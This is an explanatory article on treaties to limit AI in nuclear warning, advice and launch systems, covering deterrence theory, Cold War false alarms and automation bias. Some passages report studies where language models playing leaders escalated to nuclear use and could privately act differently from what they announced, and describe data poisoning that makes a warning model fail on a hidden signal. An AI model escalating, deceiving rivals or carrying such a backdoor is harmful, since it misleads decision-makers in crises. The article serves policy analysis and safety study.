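# Treaties to limit AI in nuclear weapons: proposals for understanding and deterrence among the nuclear powers

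## What deterrence is, and where AI enters nuclear forces

In a treaty to limit AI in nuclear weapons, nuclear-armed states would agree on what computers may do in the systems that warn of an attack, advise a leader and carry the order to fire. No such treaty existed in December 2026. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Diplomats call these five the P5. The other four are India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. All nine have shown interest in bringing advanced AI into their armed forces, according to SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute. Most of their plans for using it in nuclear forces are secret.

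Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making it plain that an attack would bring them more harm than gain. With nuclear weapons, the harm would come from retaliation. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because leaders need only "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) sets out his argument before criticising it.

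Deterrence works only if a country can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, which strategists call second-strike capability. The official American account appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, from October 2025. Correll, then the nominee to head US Strategic Command, wrote that land-based missiles, submarines and bombers together ensure that no adversary ever believes it could destroy the American ability to respond with "unacceptable damage". Submarines matter most because they are hard to find. When each side is sure it can retaliate, the result is strategic stability, in which no state gains by using nuclear weapons first or by racing to build more.

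Governments mean different things by deterrence. Since 2010, Russian doctrine has used "strategic deterrence" for a continuous effort, in peace and war, to shape an adversary's behaviour through military and non-military measures. Zatsepina regards this tradition as more coercive than the Western one and more open to early escalation. Zatsepina bases this view on doctrine and speeches, and makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear forces.

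### The minutes a leader has

Missile silos do not move, and an enemy knows where they are. A state that detects an attack on its silos can wait and retaliate with whatever survives, or it can fire its missiles before the incoming warheads land, a posture called launch on warning. The United States gained a rudimentary launch-on-warning capability with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a radar network that gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice, according to declassified documents at the National Security Archive in Washington. Satellites strengthened this capability in the early 1970s, and the Carter and Reagan administrations then wrote launch on warning into the nuclear war plan (National Security Archive, 2019).

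Long-range missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines close to its shores perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), a short briefing for members of Congress. Analysts estimate that, after the mechanical and administrative steps, the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and decide. A 2024 update from the Congressional Research Service left that estimate unchanged. Launching a response also takes time. A 1975 report from RAND, a defence research organisation, included in the National Security Archive's documents, indicates that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Subtracting those seven minutes from a fifteen-minute submarine missile flight leaves eight for detecting the attack,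 checking it, briefing the president and deciding. This calculation is rough because the numbers come from different decades, but it shows why software that saves even two minutes would be attractive.

Sources disagree about whether the United States needs to be able to launch quickly. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* traces the short launch timetable to the Cold War aim of saving silo missiles from an attack, and argues that deterrence no longer requires quick launch because most deployed US weapons are on submarines that such an attack could not reach. Correll opposes lowering the alert level of the silo missiles because a responsive and widely scattered force complicates any plan to attack the United States. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, notes that the time pressure in a nuclear crisis may be a matter of hours or days, and that a president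 can always choose not to fire and keep gathering information. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes the policy of riding out an attack before retaliating, which gives more time and lowers the risk of responding to a false alarm, but would mean accepting a nuclear detonation on American soil.

So the ten minutes are partly a result of policy. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article, concludes that nobody can judge the risk of AI warning software without knowing the forces it serves. A state with no silo missiles has nothing it must launch on warning, so a false signal does it less harm.

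### The decision, the machinery and everything nearby

A treaty limiting AI in nuclear weapons would have to distinguish nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which people who write about the subject often conflate. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, uses US military doctrine to separate them. NC2 is the exercise of the president's authority over nuclear operations, which includes managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision is made. NC3 is the sensors, computers, links and procedures that leaders and commanders use to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders.

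Some estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) put American NC3 at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. An even larger set of equipment, such as spy satellites, conventional air defences and intelligence databases, isn't part of any country's nuclear forces but affects what nuclear commanders believe. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries most about this second group. A computer-vision model that labels satellite pictures for an ordinary military purpose may shape an assessment that later reaches the president, who may not know that AI was involved.

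### Old automation and new

In one sense, AI in nuclear weapons is sixty years old. Both superpowers automated parts of early warning, missile targeting and launch planning during the Cold War. One purpose, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), was to give officials more time to deliberate. They used what engineers now call rule-based AI, in which a programmer writes the rules (if an object rises this fast on this path, report a missile) and the computer applies them. Such a system is predictable, and an engineer can trace how it reached an output, but it performs badly in situations its programmers did not foresee. Both countries found that their automated systems were prone to false alarms, and kept humans to check them.

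In machine learning, by contrast, an algorithm runs through a large set of examples and adjusts numbers, known as parameters, until the model's outputs match the right answers, without anyone writing the rules. The finished model then applies those numbers to new data. The method suits images, sonar and radar, where people recognise patterns they cannot put into words. But a large model may have billions of parameters, and an engineer cannot tell from looking at them why the model mistook a particular cloud for a missile. There have also been too few real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train models on simulated ones.

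Language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning systems that predict the next piece of a text. They can summarise reports and draft options, and they sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence. The CIA's chief technology officer suggested treating such systems as a "crazy, drunk friend", SIPRI reports. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration's official term for AI has been "super intelligence", or SI. In this setting it does not mean AI beyond human ability.)

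Read literally, a ban on "AI in NC3" would therefore outlaw equipment that the United States and Russia have relied on for decades, but most of the current debate is about machine learning and language models.

### From sensor to weapon

Most of the evidence below is American because the United States publishes far more than the other nuclear powers, but even the American record is limited. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that the public does not know how any particular state uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control.

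The chain starts with detection. In the launch-on-warning timeline from Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, infrared satellites detect the hot plume of a Russian missile about one minute after launch. Rule-based software identifies the launch, calculates the trajectory and passes both to human operators. Machine learning could help to reject false alarms by comparing the heat signature with those of known missiles or by spotting a faulty sensor. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Agahi describes American early warning as still semi-automated in November 2026, with people interpreting the incoming data.

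The next step is to assess whether this is an attack, how big it is and where it is going. AI is attractive here because it can combine many sources quickly. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software to merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats, no more than five seconds after the data arrive and preferably within two. The software is meant to produce alerts with confidence scores, and these alerts may go to a human analyst or straight into an automated process, according to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. Senior officers also see a key role for AI in command and control of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, as Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that month. Both are missile-defence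 projects and not part of NC3, but missile defence and nuclear warning watch for the same missiles, so software developed for one will probably be used in the other.

The proposals become contentious when they reach AI that advises the leader. A decision-support system is software that gathers, filters or interprets information, or suggests options, for a human who decides. Saltini collected official and expert writing from the P5 and found interest in such systems in all five states. American official documents specifically mention advanced decision-support technology for NC3, and Russian experts write about using AI to help plan retaliation. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to humans. Shanahan quotes this, but writes in the same article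 that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3 or formal NC2 procedures. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "directly" is read very narrowly. Experts may also be less keen on AI than the documents suggest. In crisis exercises that Saltini's organisation ran with participants from all five states, many chose traditional systems over AI for early warning and data analysis, though a single workshop is limited evidence.

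In every known arrangement, a person makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds no serious proposal to hand that decision to a computer. The requirement that people, not machines, make this decision is called human control. People disagree about how much else it covers, such as interpreting warnings or drawing up the list of options.

An American president's launch order can go out in minutes and cannot be recalled if the alarm that prompted it proves false, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nuclear-security organisation. Rule-based systems have long automated the communication of launch orders. Machine learning is most likely to be used to protect the communication links from hackers, and the public evidence is strongest for this use. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) mention AI for the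 cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as work in progress, though they say nuclear uses in general are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

The last stage is execution. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes how crews launched the Minuteman II, a missile now retired. An alarm sounded, a coded message came over the loudspeakers, and the crew checked that it was real before unlocking a small red safe. The whole sequence took less than five minutes. Computers have long helped to target and guide the missiles, but vehicles without crews are new. Russia has been developing Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear-armed underwater craft, and Vladimir Putin said in February 2024 that its tests were nearly complete. The American B-21 bomber can in principle fly with no one aboard. A weapon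 that travels for a long time without a human on it raises questions about recall that a missile launched by a crew does not, though neither vehicle means that a machine would decide to start a nuclear war.

Much of the known machine learning work lies outside this chain, and some of it is designed to find other countries' weapons. SIPRI lists American, British, Australian and French work on using AI to sift underwater sound, and a Chinese underwater drone designed to hunt submarines. If such systems could reliably find missile submarines, they would threaten the second strike on which deterrence rests. Even a navy that wants these systems purely for protection creates a security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. This can contribute to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict becomes nuclear through steps that neither side meant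 to have that effect.

### What a treaty could be for

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. Enemies can share these aims, and pursuing them need not mean disarmament. Limits on AI would mainly serve the first aim. They would remove no warheads, so a war would be about as destructive as before, but they might save governments some of the money a race to automate would require. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

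Some terms from those older treaties still apply. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, used to check compliance without entering the other party's territory. A confidence-building measure, such as a notification or a hotline, makes a state's conduct easier to understand without limiting its forces.

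A treaty on AI could limit what machines may do, for instance by forbidding any software to issue a launch order or by keeping language models out of the advice that reaches a head of state. It could also help each side understand the other's systems and intentions, by obliging governments to explain what their warning software does and to announce important changes before a rival discovers them. These two functions are separate, since Washington and Beijing could exchange explanations without banning anything, or sign a ban that neither could see the other obeying. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command, or thinking of reducing the human role, could be destabilising, which is a reason to want explanations even where no machine has any authority. A ban does little to reduce that fear unless the rival has some reason to believe it is being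 kept.

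## How AI in nuclear forces could lead to a war nobody wanted

### A false warning that people believe

A false alarm has to get past several people before it can start a war. First, a sensor or computer reports missiles that do not exist. The officers who check the report accept it and pass it on as a confirmed attack. The leader, believing the country's missile silos will be destroyed within minutes, orders retaliation, and the other country sees what looks like an unprovoked first strike. In the three best-known false alarms of the Cold War, people stopped this sequence because they doubted the machine's report.

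On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and silo missiles. Data from software that simulated attacks for exercises had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers meanwhile contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and within about six minutes they concluded that there was no attack.

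On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing without any pattern, the displays at different command posts didn't match, and the sensors showed no missiles. Engineers traced the fault, which recurred three days later, to a 46-cent computer chip. The warning computers constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip was changing some of the zeros to twos.

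Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, some weeks before the NATO exercise Able Archer 83, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated its own reliability as high. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said that he had been far from certain. Sunlight on high clouds had probably triggered the alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and the officers above him might have doubted the warning too, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a war.

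In all three cases, people compared the computer's output with something else they knew. A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose an attack comes on one day in a million, and warning software never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over a million days it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so any single alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. If a second sensor with the same error rate, which fails for unrelated reasons, reports the same attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 99%, because both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days.

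Checking a radar warning against satellite data protects against false alarms only if the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons. If one AI model merges the data before anyone sees them, or if developers train two models on the same simulated attacks, both confirmations may come from the same mistake. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) describes how such a mistake could arise. Developers might train a warning model on thousands of simulated surprise attacks, and the model might learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, a problem known as overfitting. In a real crisis, it could then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack.

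An operator may miss a machine's error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, along with gauges that were always right. These students caught about 59% of the problems the aid failed to mention, while students with no aid caught 97%. Students with the aid also followed its recommendations about 65% of the time when the gauges contradicted them.

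These were students in a laboratory, but soldiers have made similar errors. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its computer classified the plane as an incoming missile. Experience with AI may reduce such errors. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. Over-reliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew more.

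None of these studies tested missile-warning crews, who know the history of false alarms and may be inclined to doubt a warning. But Petrov distrusted his system partly because it was new. Crews would probably question a false alarm less if it came from a system that had been right for ten years, so making warning software more reliable could make its rare errors more dangerous.

In a recent case outside nuclear command, people acted on a false report from AI. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on unnamed sources. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One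 Seems to Care*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to generate the report, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Mehta (2026) adds in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation.

Biddle's title overstates the known facts, since boarding a ship need not have led to war. But the episode fits the worry about software outside nuclear command. Shanahan (2026) restated that worry in September, in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, and also warned that AI could speed up commanders' decisions.

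### Too little time to think

Faster decisions can cause a war even without a false alarm. If one side adopts software that finds targets and recommends strikes faster than human staff can, its rival may fear being outpaced, buy similar software and cut back on human review. In a crisis, each side could then respond to the other's last move before working out what it meant, and mistake an accident or a local commander's error for a deliberate decision. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems could start a war by speeding up this kind of escalation, amplifying people's blind spots and overwhelming leaders with information.

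*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) adds that a commander under pressure may choose from a software-generated list of options that omits a more creative solution. The software would then have limited the decision even though a person made it.

The danger grows where the same radars and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which strategists call entanglement. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's plan for linking its conventional command networks includes integration with nuclear command, control and communications systems "where appropriate". In its hypothetical example, a planner asks war-planning software for targets that would weaken the enemy's conventional forces. The software has incomplete data and gives too little weight to the fact that one of the targets also serves the enemy's nuclear command. The strike goes ahead,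 and the enemy concludes that a nuclear first strike is coming. Human planners can make this mistake too, but software makes it more likely if they assume that the computer has already checked for it.

### Deception and sabotage

An adversary could also cause the error on purpose. In data poisoning, the adversary secretly alters the examples a model learns from. The model may then pass its tests and fail only when a particular signal appears. The adversary could instead feed false data to the sensors that supply the model.

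A country has little reason to fake a warning of its own attack, because the victim might retaliate. It would be more likely to try to hide an attack or blind the other side's defences. A third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight would have a motive to fake such a warning, but it would have to break into some of the best-protected computers in the world.

Sabotage can also mislead the country that carries it out. The Arms Control Association warns that a government too confident in its own data poisoning might take risks in a crisis because it believes its opponent cannot see or respond. If the poisoning has failed, the opponent can still see what the government is doing. If officers discover that someone has tampered with their warning system, they can no longer trust it when it shows no attack, and they may be unable to tell further tampering from an ordinary fault.

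### Letting a machine launch

A leader who fears dying in a surprise attack might set up a system to retaliate even if the leadership is killed. That system, or the junior officers it relies on, could start a war by mistaking an accident or a communications failure for the leadership's death.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009). In their account, the leadership had to switch the system on during a crisis. The system then checked whether sensors for light, shock and radiation had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and whether it had lost contact with the military high command. If both were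 true, authority to launch passed to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

In this account, Perimeter was therefore semi-automatic, with people involved at the beginning and near the end. Soviet designers also considered a version with no people in the bunker but, according to Hoffman, rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. Outsiders do not know whether later upgrades have changed the officers' role.

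Perimeter's defenders argue that it made war less likely. A leader with a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a serious argument, since the alternative was to launch on warning. But it depends on the sensors, the links and the bunker crew all working in a crisis. The Soviet government also kept the system secret, so it could not deter anyone.

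Governments might one day advertise that they have automated nuclear systems. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, who found that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because the leader is less able to back down. A leader who wants to look determined therefore has a reason to give up control, and so does a rival who wants to match the threat.

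### Finding the forces that must survive

AI could also lead to war without being part of nuclear command. If a country uses drones, satellites and image-recognition software to track its rival's missile trucks and submarines, the rival might fear that a first strike could destroy its ability to retaliate. It might respond by building more warheads, preparing to launch on warning or giving local commanders more authority. Each step would make a false alarm more dangerous.

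The Arms Control Association judges that missile trucks will probably become vulnerable sooner than submarines. Finding the trucks reliably requires constant surveillance and knowledge of their routines. Swarms of cheap drones, and software that sifts radar, satellite and electronic data, could help with both. Tracking submarines across an ocean would need laser and magnetic sensors that are still immature. This is a forecast, and the Association reports no country that can already find the trucks or track submarines reliably.

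A country might come to fear a disarming strike before its rival could reliably carry one out. Suppose the country has 50 missile trucks and its rival has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, two or three would survive. If the chances were independent, the rival would have only about an 8% chance of destroying them all, which should deter any sane attacker. But the trucks' owner would expect to lose most of its force and might not want its survival to depend on the two or three left. If it moved to launch on warning, both countries would be in more danger, even though the rival still had no good reason to attack.

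Using drones to track missile launchers during a crisis adds another danger, because reconnaissance drones deep inside a country look much like drones sent to attack its missiles. If one malfunctioned and hit a launcher, the country could mistake the crash for the start of a larger attack. A treaty that covered only warning and launch systems would not address this danger.

### What language models do in simulated crises

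Much of the recent alarm about AI and nuclear war comes from experiments in which language models play national leaders. Concern about automation predates these models. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, cites a 2021 study in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. In wargames from 2024, most language models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Another study from that year found models more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Much newer models have since replaced those tested in 2024, so these two studies are now mainly of historical interest.

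In the best-known of the newer experiments, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games, of which 12 had a deadline. Every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a simulated accident replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

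In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, and in 76% at least one side reached the level of threatening an all-out nuclear attack. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

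Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. The scoring is a bigger problem. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession while its rival did something forceful would therefore lose territory. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they may have refused to make concessions partly because they had worked out how to win.

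In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) tested something close to this explanation, though their game was too different to count as a replication. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players wrote their own moves and set their own goals, and they found ways out of the crisis, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told the side with the extra weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether the goals, the free choice of moves or something else explains why their results differed from Payne's.

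A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists, changing details such as which country the model was advising and asking every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time but chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

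The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying for anyone who wants a machine adviser. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. It chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of its answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect the countries' real policies.

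The study is also limited because its questions were multiple choice and in English, and no human experts answered them for comparison. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options in a small sample of arms-control questions, 14 of 24 answers rejected them, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. This supports Kimball's worry about menus, since the original list did not include conditional cooperation.

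Language and framing can change how a model responds to questions about nuclear use. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in charge of a country that could destroy its rival with no risk of retaliation. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse when the question is worded differently.

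In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that models escalate because of the texts they learn from. The classics of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat. This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for why League and Dawson's players backed down until they had a goal that rewarded winning, so training and game design may both matter.

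These games are weak evidence of how likely a nuclear war is. As Panda and Reddie argue, a game between language models produces data about language models, not about the people who still make the decisions in real nuclear crises. In the experiments a model acts as the leader, but in a real command system it would more likely summarise reports for an analyst several steps away from the president. Its instructions would also differ and it would have secret data, which could change its behaviour. The games also cannot show whether a frightened official would follow the model's advice.

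Wargames can expose faults in a system before anyone relies on it. A tool that changes its advice when asked the same question twice has failed a basic test, whatever it would do in a real crisis. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would use open-ended wargames only for stress tests of this kind. He argues that no wargame involving language models should inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. One of his concerns is that a model may both play a side and decide the outcomes, so its errors become facts in the game.

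### When AI would make war less likely

Supporters of AI in warning systems can point to the same Cold War alarms. Exercise software in the wrong place caused one of the two American alarms, and a bad chip caused the other. A program that compared the screens with the sensors could have caught either fault within seconds. A model trained on years of satellite images might have recognised the sunlight that set off the Soviet alarm, if its training data included that rare combination of sun, cloud and orbit. But some of these improvements don't need AI. After 1980, American engineers used ordinary computing to add better error checks to the warning messages.

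AI will reduce false alarms if its errors have different causes from the errors of the sensors and people around it, and if officers can still see the original data. It will make false alarms more dangerous if it replaces several separate checks with a single score.

Faster analysis could also give a leader more of the few available minutes to think, but only if the armed forces keep the same deadline for a decision. The benefit disappears if they use the time saved to launch earlier, or if the rival responds by deploying missiles that arrive sooner.

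Planning software can also catch human mistakes. The Arms Control Association, though mostly critical, accepts that such software could assess options faster and more thoroughly than planners. If a tired officer forgot that a radar serves the enemy's nuclear forces, a program with the right data could catch the mistake. But the enemy has good reason to keep that data secret.

Surveillance can calm a crisis when it shows that the other side's missile trucks are still in their garages, but it becomes a threat when it is precise and fast enough to guide an attack on those trucks.

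All of these effects also depend on whether a country can safely wait, since a leader whose forces would survive an attack has time to check the software's reports.

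## Why mutual understanding is expected to reduce fear and miscalculation

The argument for having nuclear rivals explain themselves to each other is that neither government wants a nuclear war, but either might start one because it believes the other is about to. The argument assumes that this belief is partly mistaken, and that if each government knew more about the other's forces, software and intentions, it would fear the other less and wait longer before acting on a warning. Each step is open to question, and the theorists who developed the argument also found conditions under which it fails.

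### What an alarm means to a frightened leader

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the occasions when there is no attack. Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare enough, as in the earlier example, but a leader can only guess how rare attacks are. The table counts alarms over a period long enough to contain 1,000 real attacks.

| Leader's belief before the alarm | Alarms from real attacks | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
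|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| One in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| One in 100 | 990 | 99 | 91% |

The equipment is the same in all three rows, but a leader who thinks the rival is harmless will treat the alarm as a fault, while one who was already afraid will be nearly certain that the country is under attack. The frightened leader is right if the rival really has a one in 100 chance of attacking. The danger comes when a leader assumes those odds for a rival that has no plan to attack, and better understanding could correct that mistake.

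Better software would not correct a leader's mistaken fear of attack. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would produce a tenth as many false alarms, but the frightened leader would be 99% sure that each one was a real attack.

### The burglar downstairs

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a 1958 RAND paper by Schelling, describes a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, but he may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, so either man may fire in what he considers self-defence. The paper became a chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition).

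The example suggests that each side's fear will increase the other's until somebody shoots. Schelling asked whether this could happen between players who calculate calmly, and in his first model it did not. In that model, each side gets 1 if there is peace, *h* (which is less than 1) if it carries out a successful surprise attack, −*h* if it suffers one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or accident.

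Suppose peace is worth 1 to a government, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and a war in which both sides attack is worth 0. If the other side's chance of attacking is *p*, holding back is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph* on average and striking is worth (1 − *p*)*h*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is below 1 − *h*. If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance of attack is below 50%. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, the limit drops to 10%.

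When the danger is below the limit, worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing to it, because both sides can see that neither has a reason to strike. Above the limit, both attack at once. Schelling concluded in a footnote that if the burglar and the householder could talk and check that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would gain by cheating. But talking works only if the danger is below the limit to begin with.

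A government can also raise the limit by making surprise attacks, including its own, less rewarding. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they cannot do business. By the same logic, a country may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

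The spiral of fear returns once warning systems make mistakes. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull or raise a false alarm over a real seagull, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid will demand less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival notices the greater danger and also demands less evidence.

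Whether the spiral stops depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half of any increase it sees in the other's. An initial increase of one percentage point on one side would then settle at about 1.3 points on that side and 0.7 on the other. If each side instead responded with an increase larger than the one it saw, the spiral would not stop within the model.

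Both sides would be safer if both demanded more evidence of an attack before responding. Schelling saw that this would be hard to put in a treaty because the important settings, such as how long officers will wait to be sure, are rules for future decisions, which an outsider cannot observe. The other side might also discover a broken promise only when a war began. He therefore preferred changes that an opponent could see, such as more accurate warning systems on both sides and forces poorly suited to surprise attack.

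AI warning software adds more hidden settings, such as the confidence score that triggers an alert. A more accurate model could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. But Schelling warned that some improvements in warning technology would lead each side to choose settings that cause more false alarms.

He also noted that two countries have less reason to relax their alert systems if they fear a third. If the United States worries about both Russia and China, it cannot make its warning system less sensitive for only one of them.

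### How defensive steps come to look like threats

Unlike Schelling's players, who know exactly how likely the other is to attack, real governments have to guess. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders tend to see a rival's behaviour as more hostile and better coordinated than it is. They also know that their own weapons are for defence and assume that the rival knows it too, so when the rival reacts with alarm, they take the reaction as a sign of bad intentions.

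*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Military AI is hard to classify in this way. A program that recognises missile trucks in satellite pictures can warn of an attack or guide one, and the two uses look alike from outside. An explanation from the program's owner might help if the rival believes it. But no explanation can make attacking harder, and a country whose missiles are easy to destroy has reason to worry however well it understands its rival.

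A rival that feels threatened may try to counter the technology as well as copy it. If one of the P5 adopts AI that detects enemy movements unusually fast, the others may build cyber weapons to blind or deceive it, or change their nuclear doctrine to offset it, according to *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025).

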